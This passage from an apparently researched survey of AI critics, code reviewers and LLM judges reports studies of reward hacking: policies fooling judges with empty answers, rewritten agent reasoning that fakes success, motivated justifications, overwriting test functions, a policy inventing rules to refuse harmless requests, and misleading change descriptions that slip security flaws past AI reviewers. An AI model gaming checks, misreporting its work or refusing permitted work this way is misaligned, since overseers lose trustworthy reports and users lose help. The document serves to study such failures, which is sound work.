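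In one example from the paper, two critics that had not yet been trained with TAISCORE reviewed a martial-arts story that was supposed to be built around calligraphy. The smaller critic asked for a former rival, a larger role for the mentor and a clearer link between calligraphy and freedom, and the writer did most of this. The larger one wanted the symbolism, the villain's motives, the climax and the ending reworked together, and the writer adopted only scattered pieces. A judge rated the larger critic's comments higher as criticism (9.00 against 8.33 out of 10) but found that the writer followed them far less (3.50 against 8.75). Kim and colleagues call this a "reachability gap", and they chose the example because it shows the pattern. Over 1,000 prompts, the larger critic's comments were only slightly better as criticism and the same writer followed them slightly less, yet the texts revised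 with them improved slightly more.

Kim and colleagues did not measure whether training made the critic drop such objections; they report no hit rate before or after training, and no count of correct objections lost. One of their results is consistent with a loss. They trained three critics from the same starting point, each with a different writer, then used each critic to train Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B gained 2.29 points with the critic trained with the weakest writer, and 3.63 with the critic trained with Qwen3-8B itself. Critics trained with weak writers may have learned to make less demanding criticisms, or to look for weaknesses that Qwen3-8B doesn't have.

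If the critic's only job is to improve this writer, it makes sense to drop advice the writer can't use, and retraining the critic as the writer improves could bring back the harder objections. Losing those objections matters if anyone also uses the critic to judge the work's quality. An editor who wanted to know what was wrong with the martial-arts story would need the objection about its structure even if the writer couldn't fix it. Rewarding critics directly for correct verdicts protects against this loss, as does rewarding them for finding failures that an outside check confirms, but few such checks exist for writing.

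### Code reviewers tuned on what programmers do

*Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) applied the same idea to code review. One of its rewards depends on whether another model can make the correct code edit from the reviewer's comment. Companies that have deployed a reviewer have a more direct signal, because they can see what programmers do with its comments.

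Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, also sells a code reviewer called Bugbot. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao reports that when Bugbot left beta in July 2025, programmers had resolved 52% of the bugs it identified by the time they merged their code, "indicating the rest were false positives". The later figure is 78%, based on about 50,000 pull requests in public repositories, with a language model judging whether each comment had been addressed. Zhao does not say whether the two figures cover comparable projects. For most of the time between the two measurements, Cursor's team tested changes to Bugbot and released those that improved the resolution rate.

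Bugbot now also writes rules for individual projects, based on downvotes, programmers' replies, and problems that human reviewers raised and Bugbot had missed. It can automatically switch off a rule that keeps getting negative reactions. The human reviewers' comments are important because they can lead Bugbot to raise more objections, but they help only with flaws that a person noticed.

*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained filter that Atlassian, the company behind the project tracker Jira, puts between its AI code reviewer and the programmer. Atlassian labelled more than 53,000 of the reviewer's comments by whether the programmer later changed the line each was attached to, then trained a small language model to predict that label. The reviewer posts only comments that score above a threshold. The filter is given the comment but not the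 code, so it can learn what sort of comment programmers tend to act on but can't check whether a comment is right. A separate model checks the facts before comments reach the filter.

ByteDance's AI code reviewer applies 219 rules, each for a type of problem. *BITSAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tracks the "Outdated Rate", the share of comments after which someone changes a flagged line. If a rule's comments are usually correct but programmers seldom change the code, the team considers retiring the rule. The paper's example is a comment objecting to an unexplained number 100 in a program. The comment was correct by the language's standards, but the programmer disliked it. For Go code, one of ByteDance's main languages, the rate was about 15% for the first ten weeks and peaked at 26.7% in week 18, after the team had begun removing rules.

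Few programmers would mind losing the complaint about the number 100. But the rate at which programmers act on comments doesn't reliably separate trivial comments from serious ones. They changed the code after 31.5% of comments about spelling, 17.9% of those about programs that fail to release resources, and 11.5% of those about SQL injection, a way of attacking a database. The SQL figure rests on very few comments, and Sun and colleagues don't say which rules the team removed. Still, a team that applied the criterion mechanically would keep the spelling rule and question the SQL injection rule.

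OpenAI, which also tunes its reviewer for precision, uses a different standard. Trębacz and colleagues want comments that maximise

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{human verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where each $C$ is a cost. Suppose a comment has a 40% chance of being right about a bug that would cost 20 hours, takes an hour to check, and wastes two further hours if it is wrong. Its value is 8 − 1 − 1.2 = 5.8 hours, so the reviewer should post it. A comment that is certainly right about a typo may not be worth the time it takes to read. A reviewer tuned for resolution rate could well do the opposite, since a typo takes seconds to fix.

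Trębacz and colleagues report that, within OpenAI, authors change the code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure is 46% for code written entirely by Codex and 53% for code written by people. The researchers treat the similar rates as a sign that Codex has not learned to evade its reviewer. This is weak evidence, because neither rate includes bugs that the reviewer never mentions.

### How dropping correct comments raises the rate

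An invented example shows the incentive. A reviewer posts 50 comments a week on average about local bugs and 20 about the program's design, and 90% of each group are valid. Programmers resolve 45% of the bug comments and 15% of the design comments, which take much longer to deal with.

| | Comments | Valid | Resolved | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local bugs | 50 | 45 | 22.5 | 45% |
| Design | 20 | 18 | 3 | 15% |
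| Both | 70 | 63 | 25.5 | 36% |

If the company switches off the design comments, the resolution rate rises from 36% to 45%, while the number of valid objections falls from 63 to 45. Precision stays at 90%, so neither measure would show the loss. Counting every unresolved comment as a false positive would give 44.5 false positives among the original 70 comments, when there were only 7.

Atlassian's real figures show a weaker version of the same pattern. *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?* (Goldman, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,000 of the AI reviewer's comments. Code authors resolved 43.3% of comments about readability, 41.9% about bugs, 36.2% about maintainability and 28.6% about design. The researchers suggest that design problems often need broader changes and more discussion. They counted a comment as resolved only if the code author changed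 the exact line it was attached to, which probably undercounts responses to design comments.

At most 361 of the 4,000 comments were about design, so dropping them all would have raised the share of comments that authors acted on only from 39% to about 40%. Dropping the maintainability comments too would have raised it to 43%, but authors had acted on 483 of those. A company that tracked the number of comments acted on, as well as the share, would notice the loss.

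Atlassian concluded from the study that the AI reviewer should concentrate on the kinds of comment that programmers resolve, while people "focus on higher-level improvements". That division of labour is reasonable if people do make the higher-level comments. However, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues found that pull requests with comments from the AI reviewer had 35.6% fewer human comments than those without, and that the average number of human comments fell after Atlassian introduced the reviewer widely. They present this as a saving in effort, which it may be, but they don't report whether the missing comments included the design criticism left to people.

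The rate can also mislead in the other direction, because a programmer may change a line without fixing the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) tested a rule that treats a comment as resolved once its line has changed. On artificial histories of small programs, the rule marked 72.9% of the problems that were still present as resolved. Real projects may behave differently, but Atlassian and ByteDance both rely on line changes. A reviewer tuned on line changes could improve its score by commenting on lines that programmers were about to rewrite anyway.

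### The case for listening to programmers

Programmers are often right to ignore AI reviewers. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied replies to CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, in 239 open-source projects. Programmers accepted 36.4% of its comments, started a discussion about 7.3% and rejected 56.3%. Of the comments reporting that code would not work properly, they rejected 35.8% as invalid, a category that includes false alarms, repetitions and suggestions outside the scope of the change. The study covers only the 31,073 comments that received a reply, out of nearly 333,000, so the rates may not hold for the rest. Only about a quarter of the comments from the AI reviewer used at ByteDance were correct at first. When a reviewer is that inaccurate, an unresolved comment is probably a false alarm, so tuning the reviewer on whether its comments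 get resolved removes mostly bad ones.

Not every rejected comment was wrong. When CodeRabbit suggested ways to make code easier to maintain, programmers rejected 25.1% of the comments as invalid and 31.6% because they did not fit the team's practices. Lin and colleagues propose training a model to predict which comments will be rejected and blocking those before anyone sees them. This filter would block both kinds, including comments that conflict with a team's practices when the practices are the problem.

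A reviewer is also no help if people ignore it. Sun and colleagues found that programmers who received too many comments stopped reading any of them. In the invented example, cutting the design comments might lead programmers to read the others more carefully. If they then resolved more than 51% of the bug comments, up from 45%, they would fix more problems in total than before. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the neglected design flaws cause later.

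Cursor has the best evidence that a reviewer's resolution rate can rise without the reviewer raising fewer objections. Zhao reports that Bugbot's resolution rate rose while it found more bugs. If both rose for similar code, programmers were fixing more of what Bugbot found, which makes it unlikely that Bugbot became less critical overall. It could still have become less likely to raise one kind of flaw while it improved on the others. Better models can also reduce the tradeoff between recall and precision. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5.1-Codex, with access to the whole codebase, had higher recall and higher precision than GPT-5.

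Atlassian reports that the resolution rate stayed very consistent, even within categories such as bugs and design, when it compared two models that wrote the comments, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The filter was in place for both models, so this comparison doesn't show the filter's effect. Atlassian also says that the filter raised the resolution rate while "coverage or prevalence" stayed similar, which counts against a large drop in the number of comments. The mix of comments could still have changed.

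### Who measures the hit rate

To show whether tuning makes a reviewer stop raising correct objections, a company would have to publish hit rates from before and after each change, broken down by type and severity. Outside researchers have some of the necessary tests. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) gives AI reviewers 265 tasks that each contain a known flaw, and counts how many flaws they catch and how many comments they write. *CR-Bench* (2026) breaks recall down by type of bug, effect and severity. The reviewers it tested caught severe defects more often than minor ones, the opposite of what one would fear if spelling corrections made up much of the resolution rate. Neither paper compares reviewers before and after tuning.

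ByteDance comes closest to reporting a before-and-after comparison. Its reviewer has a second model that discards comments it judges to be mistaken. On a test set of 1,397 examples, this filter raised precision from 57.0% to 65.6% and lowered recall from 45.5% to 39.8%. For code defects, recall fell from 43.7% to 33.8%, so the filter threw out nearly a quarter of the defects the reviewer had found. For maintainability and readability, it threw out about 7% of the issues found. Sun and colleagues trained this filter to remove incorrect comments, not ignored ones, and they give no such figures for the rules they retired because programmers weren't acting on them.

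Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so the test leaves out anything the earlier reviewer missed. Their reviewer caught a larger share of the problems in human-written code than in code written by Codex, though resolution rates were similar for the two. They plot recall against the amount of computation the reviewer uses, but do not compare recall before and after the tuning for precision.

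Zhao gives no hit rate for Bugbot. Atlassian says that its older filters, which let through only certain categories of comment, improved precision "albeit giving up recall", but doesn't say how much recall they gave up. For the newer filter, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues compared the AI reviewer's comments with human comments on the same code. At least one AI comment matched a human one in only 7% of pull requests. This figure isn't a hit rate, because people also miss flaws and raise trivial points, and the researchers note that an AI comment can be useful without matching. Atlassian could get closer to a hit rate with little effort. Its reviewer writes every comment before the filter runs, so engineers could check a random sample of the blocked comments and estimate how many were correct.

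## Answers that win a judge's approval without being better

In the Game24 experiment, a policy won a frozen critic's approval while getting worse at the puzzle. Other experiments, most using one policy and one frozen judge, show how such exploits arise and what limits them.

### How training finds the errors

A hypothetical judge accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 95% of ordinary wrong ones, but it accepts one rare kind of wrong answer 90% of the time. If that kind makes up one in a thousand answers in the test set, the judge still judges 94.9% of the set correctly, and its developers would hardly notice the flaw.

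Suppose a policy starts out giving blind-spot answers just as rarely, and trains on a problem it cannot solve. For the training objective given earlier, in which $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference copy, the best possible policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training in effect multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, ordinary wrong answers have an average reward of 0.05 and a multiplier of 1.6, while blind-spot answers have an average reward of 0.90 and a multiplier of about 8,100. The blind-spot answers' share of the policy's answers rises from 0.1% to 83%, and the judge's accuracy on this problem falls to 24%.

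If the policy could already solve the problem one time in five, right answers would displace the rest, and blind-spot answers would end up at only 0.3%. Doubling $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference copy, would limit blind-spot answers to 7% on the unsolvable problem. But on a problem that the policy at first solves 1% of the time, it would also cut the share of right answers after training from 93% to 46%.

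The formula treats each problem separately, but a model learns habits that carry over between problems. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that the carry-over depends on whether the judge's errors follow a pattern. In 814 training runs, they taught models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or admit that they didn't know. One artificial grader accepted wrong answers by an arbitrary rule that no model could learn. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the trained model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of those to new questions, the rate expected by chance. When a grader favoured long answers, the model also wrote long answers to new questions in all eight runs. A judge's bias towards some form of answer can therefore do more damage than scattered mistakes, because it can affect everything the model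 writes.

### Which errors the policy exploits first

A judge's blind spot does no harm in training if the policy never gives answers that fall into it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) therefore predict exploitation by multiplying how often the starting policy gives a certain kind of answer by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. They call the result exposure, and it measures how often that kind of answer earns a reward. In the invented example, a training step with 256 answers would reward 256 × 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.23 blind-spot answers on average.

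The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems against seven judges, using one judge per run. The judges saw the correct answer, and the six tested for accuracy were right on 93% to 99% of the policy's ordinary answers. However, most of the judges sometimes accepted answers with no content, such as a stray symbol or a bare claim to be correct. The researchers studied 14 kinds of these empty answers. Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 answers were of these kinds, and three control runs with clean fine-tuning data produced no exploitation within 300 steps. For the other 33 runs of the main experiment, the researchers added all 14 kinds to the policy's fine-tuning data, each at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%.

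The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of those runs, and each time the kind of answer with the highest exposure became common first. Predictions based only on the judge's error rates would have identified that kind in 6 runs, and predictions based only on the policy's tendencies in 2. All 12 runs used hard problems, which the policy had initially solved in one or two of eight attempts. Training compares answers to the same problem, so an accepted empty answer counts about 2.6 times as much on hard problems, where the judge rejects most other answers.

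Neither a judge's general accuracy nor its size reliably predicted whether a policy would exploit it. Of two related judges, the one that was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers accepted empty answers more often than the one that was 93.3% accurate. As a result, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and the other in only one. A judge with 35 billion parameters accepted one kind of empty answer on 85% of problems. xVerify, a half-billion-parameter model built to check answers, accepted each of the 14 kinds on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

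Lyu and colleagues repeated two of the runs with a rule that rejected the kind of answer that had exploited the judge. Another kind took over each time, and exploitation began only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

Planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than a developer is likely to leave in by accident. The predictions also held in six other runs with only two kinds of planted answer, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. But the experiments can't show how long a policy with clean data would take to find these answers, or what a larger policy might find outside the 14 kinds.

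A person can easily recognise an answer with no content. But a judge that scores essays or medical advice may have milder biases, and its developers usually can't tell how much of a rising score reflects better answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by adding a known bias themselves. In rubric-based training, a judge scores each answer against a written list of criteria. The researchers used Qwen3.5-27B both to give this score and to check separately for one chosen feature, which earned the answer a bonus of 0.5. Because they recorded the score and the bonus separately, they could see when the policy began to exploit the bonus.

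They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets with four different features, and the policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations.

| Training data | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
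| Health advice | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health advice | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and in poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both, and a ratio below 1 means it was more common in poor answers. On both datasets, the policy took longer to exploit features with lower ratios. The researchers suggest that training for quality also reinforces any feature that happens to accompany it, so a policy can discover a judge's bias while its answers are really improving. The result comes from only six runs, but it fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a policy exploits what it already tends to do.

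The exploits also made the models worse. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses an AI judge, the scores of some exploiting models barely fell. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge rewards the same features.

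### Judge strength and policy strength

If exploitation depends on how far the judge is ahead of the policy, developers have to upgrade the judge whenever the policy improves. If it depends on the judge's own ability, a good judge should also resist exploitation by stronger policies. Wang designed the experiments with small mathematics policies described earlier to compare these explanations. Wang paired two Qwen2.5 policies with eight frozen judges in 12 combinations, and chose in advance two comparisons for which the explanations predict different results.

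| Comparison | Policy size (parameters) | Judge size (parameters) | Judge's size relative to policy | Steps to 30% exploitation | Final exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 6.3 | 17.4 | 82% |
| A | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 4.9 | 44.8 | 41% |
| B | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.1 | 14.0 | 98% |
| B | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 2.0 | 22.5 | 65% |

Here 0% exploitation means the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than at the start, and 100% means it accepts them all. In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was exploited sooner and more heavily. That contradicts the idea that the lead protects the judge, and suggests that the judge's own ability matters more.

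The evidence is not conclusive. Across all 12 combinations, final exploitation correlated at −0.69 with the judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and at −0.30 with its lead over the policy. With so few combinations, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it could solve about as many problems (58.5%, compared with 61%). The study therefore provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the policy, where Kenton and colleagues found that weakening the judge further sped up exploitation.

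The policies won more approval, but no combination of policy and judge raised accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25% while the judge's acceptance of the same answers rose from 57% to 91%. With the two weakest judges, its accuracy fell to 9% and 2%. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, accuracy ended where it began. When Wang used the correct answers as the reward instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the training method could work for that policy with a better reward. The smaller policy made no clear gain with either reward.

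The wrong answers the judges accepted were mostly ordinary mistakes in fluent prose, so a filter for strange-looking text would catch few of them. Of 220 that Wang examined, 127 used the wrong method, 54 contained an arithmetic error and 28 misread a quantity. In one, the policy correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31.

### Judges that reason before they score

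Wang's judges answered yes or no without reasoning first. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that reason in writing provide a better training reward. Their reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 164,000 answers to general requests on a scale of 0 to 9, and they trained much smaller Qwen3 judges to predict those scores. Some of these judges scored answers immediately and others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges also learned from the reference judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the frozen judges, for up to 1,200 steps.

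In the table, agreement is on a scale where 100 means that the judge and the reference judge always give the same score.

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Who gave the trained policies high scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, immediate score | 87.8 | Training judge only |
| The same, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Training judge only |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned without examples | 85.1 | Training judge only |
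| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 85.9 | Both judges |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | Both judges |

When the training judges scored immediately, the reference judge's scores for the policies rose at first and then fell, while the training judges' scores approached the maximum. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither they nor a penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevented the fall. A judge's agreement with the reference judge on ordinary answers didn't predict whether the policies would exploit it. They exploited even the 14-billion-parameter judge with a rubric, which agreed with the reference judge most closely.

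The Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge learned to refuse harmless requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, even though the last two rows look like a success. The policy invented a rule that forbade the request, then added an assessment that praised the refusal. The researchers found this pattern consistently in the 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions to warn against it, but the refusals still got high scores.

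The exploit also worked on a public benchmark. Arena-Hard's creative writing test uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's answers with a baseline model's. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), both far more capable. On the benchmark's harder general prompts, it scored only 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. It had learned to add invented requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

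The small reasoning judges may have learned the reference judge's blind spots along with its reasoning. That would explain why policies trained with the other judges got high scores only from their own judge, but it doesn't explain the result with GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. Liu and colleagues also found that the other two policies did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so the exploit doesn't appear every time. The reference judge's scores climbed fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps, and a developer who stopped earlier might have missed the exploit. A developer who looked only at scores would have concluded that training was going very well.

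### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

Stronger judges did better in an experiment at Scale AI. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, the model that Liu and colleagues' policies had deceived, as the training judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers with the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

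With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving. Over these runs, the stronger judge reduced exploitation rather than just delaying it. A judge that scores answers against specific points for each question is probably harder to satisfy with an empty refusal than one asked for an overall score.

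Both judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a point without stating it, or mentioned something loosely related. The weak judge made these mistakes about seven times as often.

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the answers of the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without a rubric it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Without the rubric, it also rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

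In a sample of the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and 8.6% to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. The policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation and did not test rubrics with more penalties. The ratings without a rubric also came from AI judges, though all three agreed on the direction. If the explanation is right, a more capable judge would not help, because the problem is what the developers asked it to reward.

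### Adding judges, retraining them and using known answers

A model can exploit several judges at once if they make the same mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics, rewarding it according to its own current estimate of whether each answer was right. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching training with the answer key, so training on a judge's approval can improve a model a great deal before the model learns to exploit the judge. But when training continued far beyond this, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Averaging the model's verdict with those of three frozen models from other developers made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

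Zhou found a similar result with the mathematics answers that had become more convincing but not more correct. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, and using the panel's verdict as the training reward did not solve the problem.

Yue and Vance measured how much judges' errors overlap. When one judge rejected a correct answer on a set of factual questions, at least two of three judges from other developers also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. In another test, one strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The policy it trained then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, including ones that never came up in training. Policies trained with a majority vote of five equally strict judges still refused 85% or 95% of these questions, depending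 on the model. These errors are wrongful rejections, but a vote also fails to correct wrongful approvals when most of the judges share them.

Retraining the judge on known exploits may not stop a policy from exploiting it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training on clinical counselling and creative writing, in which most of the policy's answers came to contain patterns that the reward model favoured. The researchers retrained the reward model on the patterns they had found, but the policy still exploited it. The reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after, so the researchers could not tell from accuracy whether the retraining had worked.

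Policies could train for longer and wrote better answers when a system kept looking for new patterns during training and penalized each one as it appeared. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that blocking one exploit soon leads to another. Because the policy keeps changing, developers have to keep checking for new patterns. Applying the penalties to every answer also adds to the cost of training.

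Judges kept out of training are better at detecting exploitation than at preventing it. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel revealed errors that were not apparent from GPT-4o-mini's rising scores. But a held-out judge doesn't help when it makes the same errors as the training judge, as the reference judge did in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

Comparing early answers with late ones can reveal exploitation even without a trustworthy score. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that reads training logs this way, without access to the separate record of bonuses. It detected all six exploits, five within 16 steps of when they began and the sixth 82 steps late. Monitors that checked training one step at a time missed three of the six.

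The most effective safeguard in these studies was a small number of known answers. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long training run but showed the judge the correct answer on 10% of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable, and when the judge saw correct answers on only 1% of problems, it declined slightly. This may be partly because their reward was the logarithm of the judge's estimate that the answer is right. Raising that estimate from 90% to 99% adds only about 0.1 to the reward, while an estimate of 0.01% gives a reward of −9.2. One confident rejection can therefore cancel the gain from fooling the judge on many other problems. With a reward between 0 and 1, the same effect might require more known answers. For essays or counselling, where there is no single correct answer to show the judge, developers would need another outside check.

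## Justifications offered in place of changed behaviour

A policy's output often includes an account of its work, such as a code comment, a summary of an agent's actions, or a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). If the judge reads this account, the policy can win approval by changing only the account. Suppose the function that treats /safedir_old as part of /safedir comes with the comment "path fully resolved, so files outside the folder are unreachable". The bug is still there, but a judge that rejected the function without the comment might now accept it.

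In this form of appeasement, a policy keeps behaving the same way but changes its explanation until the judge accepts it. This differs from the exploits in the mathematics experiments, where training changed the answers, and from honestly giving a good reason. If a reviewer objects to a password in a test file and the policy truthfully replies that it is a dummy, the reviewer should withdraw the objection even though the code hasn't changed. The reply states a fact that makes the code acceptable, and the reviewer can check it. The comment about the path, by contrast, is false and doesn't make the function any safer.

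A judge should consider a policy's account of its work, but it risks accepting that account without checking it. Researchers can test for this by rewriting the account while keeping the policy's conduct fixed.

### The same conduct, described differently

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) applied this test to 800 records of AI agents using websites for tasks such as shopping and booking. Each record contains the agent's actions, its reasoning and what was on the screen. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite only the reasoning. In one record, the user wanted a hot-spring package starting on March 30, but the agent clicked on March 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected the mistake and marked the attempt as a failure. Claude rewrote the reasoning to say that the agent had selected March 30 and that the system had confirmed the date. Gemini then marked the same clicks as a success.

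Invented progress of this kind raised the share of failed attempts that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V approved by 20 to 30 percentage points. A more confident tone, with no new claims, typically added 5 to 10 points. Some judges were less affected, but even o4-mini's rate more than doubled under one kind of rewriting, a rise of 7.5 points. Trouble reading screenshots explains only part of the effect. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions, invented progress still raised GPT-4o's rate by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 points with screenshots.

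The researchers also ran two live versions of an agent based on GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. They told one to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and play problems down. The two succeeded about equally often, but one judge overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 percentage points and another by 22.9.

People can also refine a misleading account until it gets past a reviewer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes an experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues, who wrote misleading descriptions of code changes for AI reviewers. After repeated refinement, the descriptions got 32 of 33 real security flaws past reviewers in production systems. Blunter descriptions sometimes backfired by raising suspicion.

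In all these experiments, people decided that the account should mislead. The next question is whether training can lead a policy to produce such accounts without being told to.

### Principles reinterpreted to fit a trained habit

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, towards one behaviour in each of five settings, then gave it written principles that required the opposite.

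| Task | Behaviour rewarded in training | Behaviour the principles required |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Complying | Avoiding harm |
| Choice between a gamble and a sure thing | Choosing the sure thing | Choosing the gamble |
| The same | Choosing the gamble | Choosing the sure thing |
| Choice between a reward now and a larger one later | Waiting | Taking the reward now |
| The same | Taking the reward now | Waiting |

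For each training prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, each with its reasoning. The researchers used the highest-scoring answer as a good example and the lowest-scoring one as a bad example. They repeated this for ten rounds, then tested the model on about 60 new prompts per setting, with the principles added.

As training went on, the model followed the principles less and less, reinterpreting them rather than openly rejecting them. One version had learned to choose the sure thing before it received principles requiring it to seek the highest potential reward. It still chose the sure thing, and reasoned that the highest potential reward was "the certainty of finding unique mindfulness tools". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully "motivated", or bent to fit a conclusion). Its average ratings went from mostly genuine to highly motivated during training.

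In a few cases the judge model also accepted the reasoning. One prompt offered a katana now or a legendary sword in a year, under principles that favoured the greatest long-term benefit. The model chose the katana, and its reasoning was that it might not need a sword in a year. The judge called this "a reasonable interpretation" and marked the choice as correct. Howe and Carroll report that the judge correctly rejected such answers when it saw them without the reasoning. They describe these cases as a small share of the total but give no exact rate.

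The test prompts probably exaggerate the effect. In the four settings with a choice between two options, the prompt began with a question about what the model wanted to do. It then instructed the model to explain how its preferred choice fulfilled any principle it seemed to conflict with, which is close to telling it to rationalise. With prompts that left out the question and argued for the required option, the model obeyed more often, but its obedience still declined during training in most of these settings. The reasoning also became more motivated in the harmful-request setting, where the prompt included no question about preferences.

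The ratings are also rough. The judge missed 20% of the motivated reasoning with an earlier prompt, and seems to have flagged genuine reasoning as motivated with the final one. In the setting where the model had learned to play safe, it still followed the principles almost 60% of the time after one round, but the judge rated only 45% of its reasoning as mostly genuine or better.

No critic selected these justifications. In the four choice settings, the training reward depended on which option the model recommended. For harmful requests, another copy of Llama scored how fully the model complied with the request, but not whether it followed the principles, which the researchers added only after training. The experiment therefore shows that conflicting demands can lead a policy to produce justifications that could appease a critic. If some of them then convinced a judge that supplied the reward,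 training could make them more common.

### Explanations under a judge's penalty

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes an experiment in which a judge did take part in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model overwrite the function that ran the tests, so that any program passed. The judge, a larger Qwen3 model, checked each answer for cheating, and the researchers took points off when it found some. Qwen3-4B wrote no chain of thought, so any explanations appeared in the answer itself, as prose or code comments.

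Passing the tests earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned another half point. The paper's figures imply that the penalty was also 3 points. If $h$ is the judge's hit rate on cheating and $f$ its false-alarm rate, and the policy solves 35% of problems honestly, the average rewards are

$$\text{cheat: } 3.5 - 3h \qquad\quad \text{attempt honestly: } 1.55 - 3f$$
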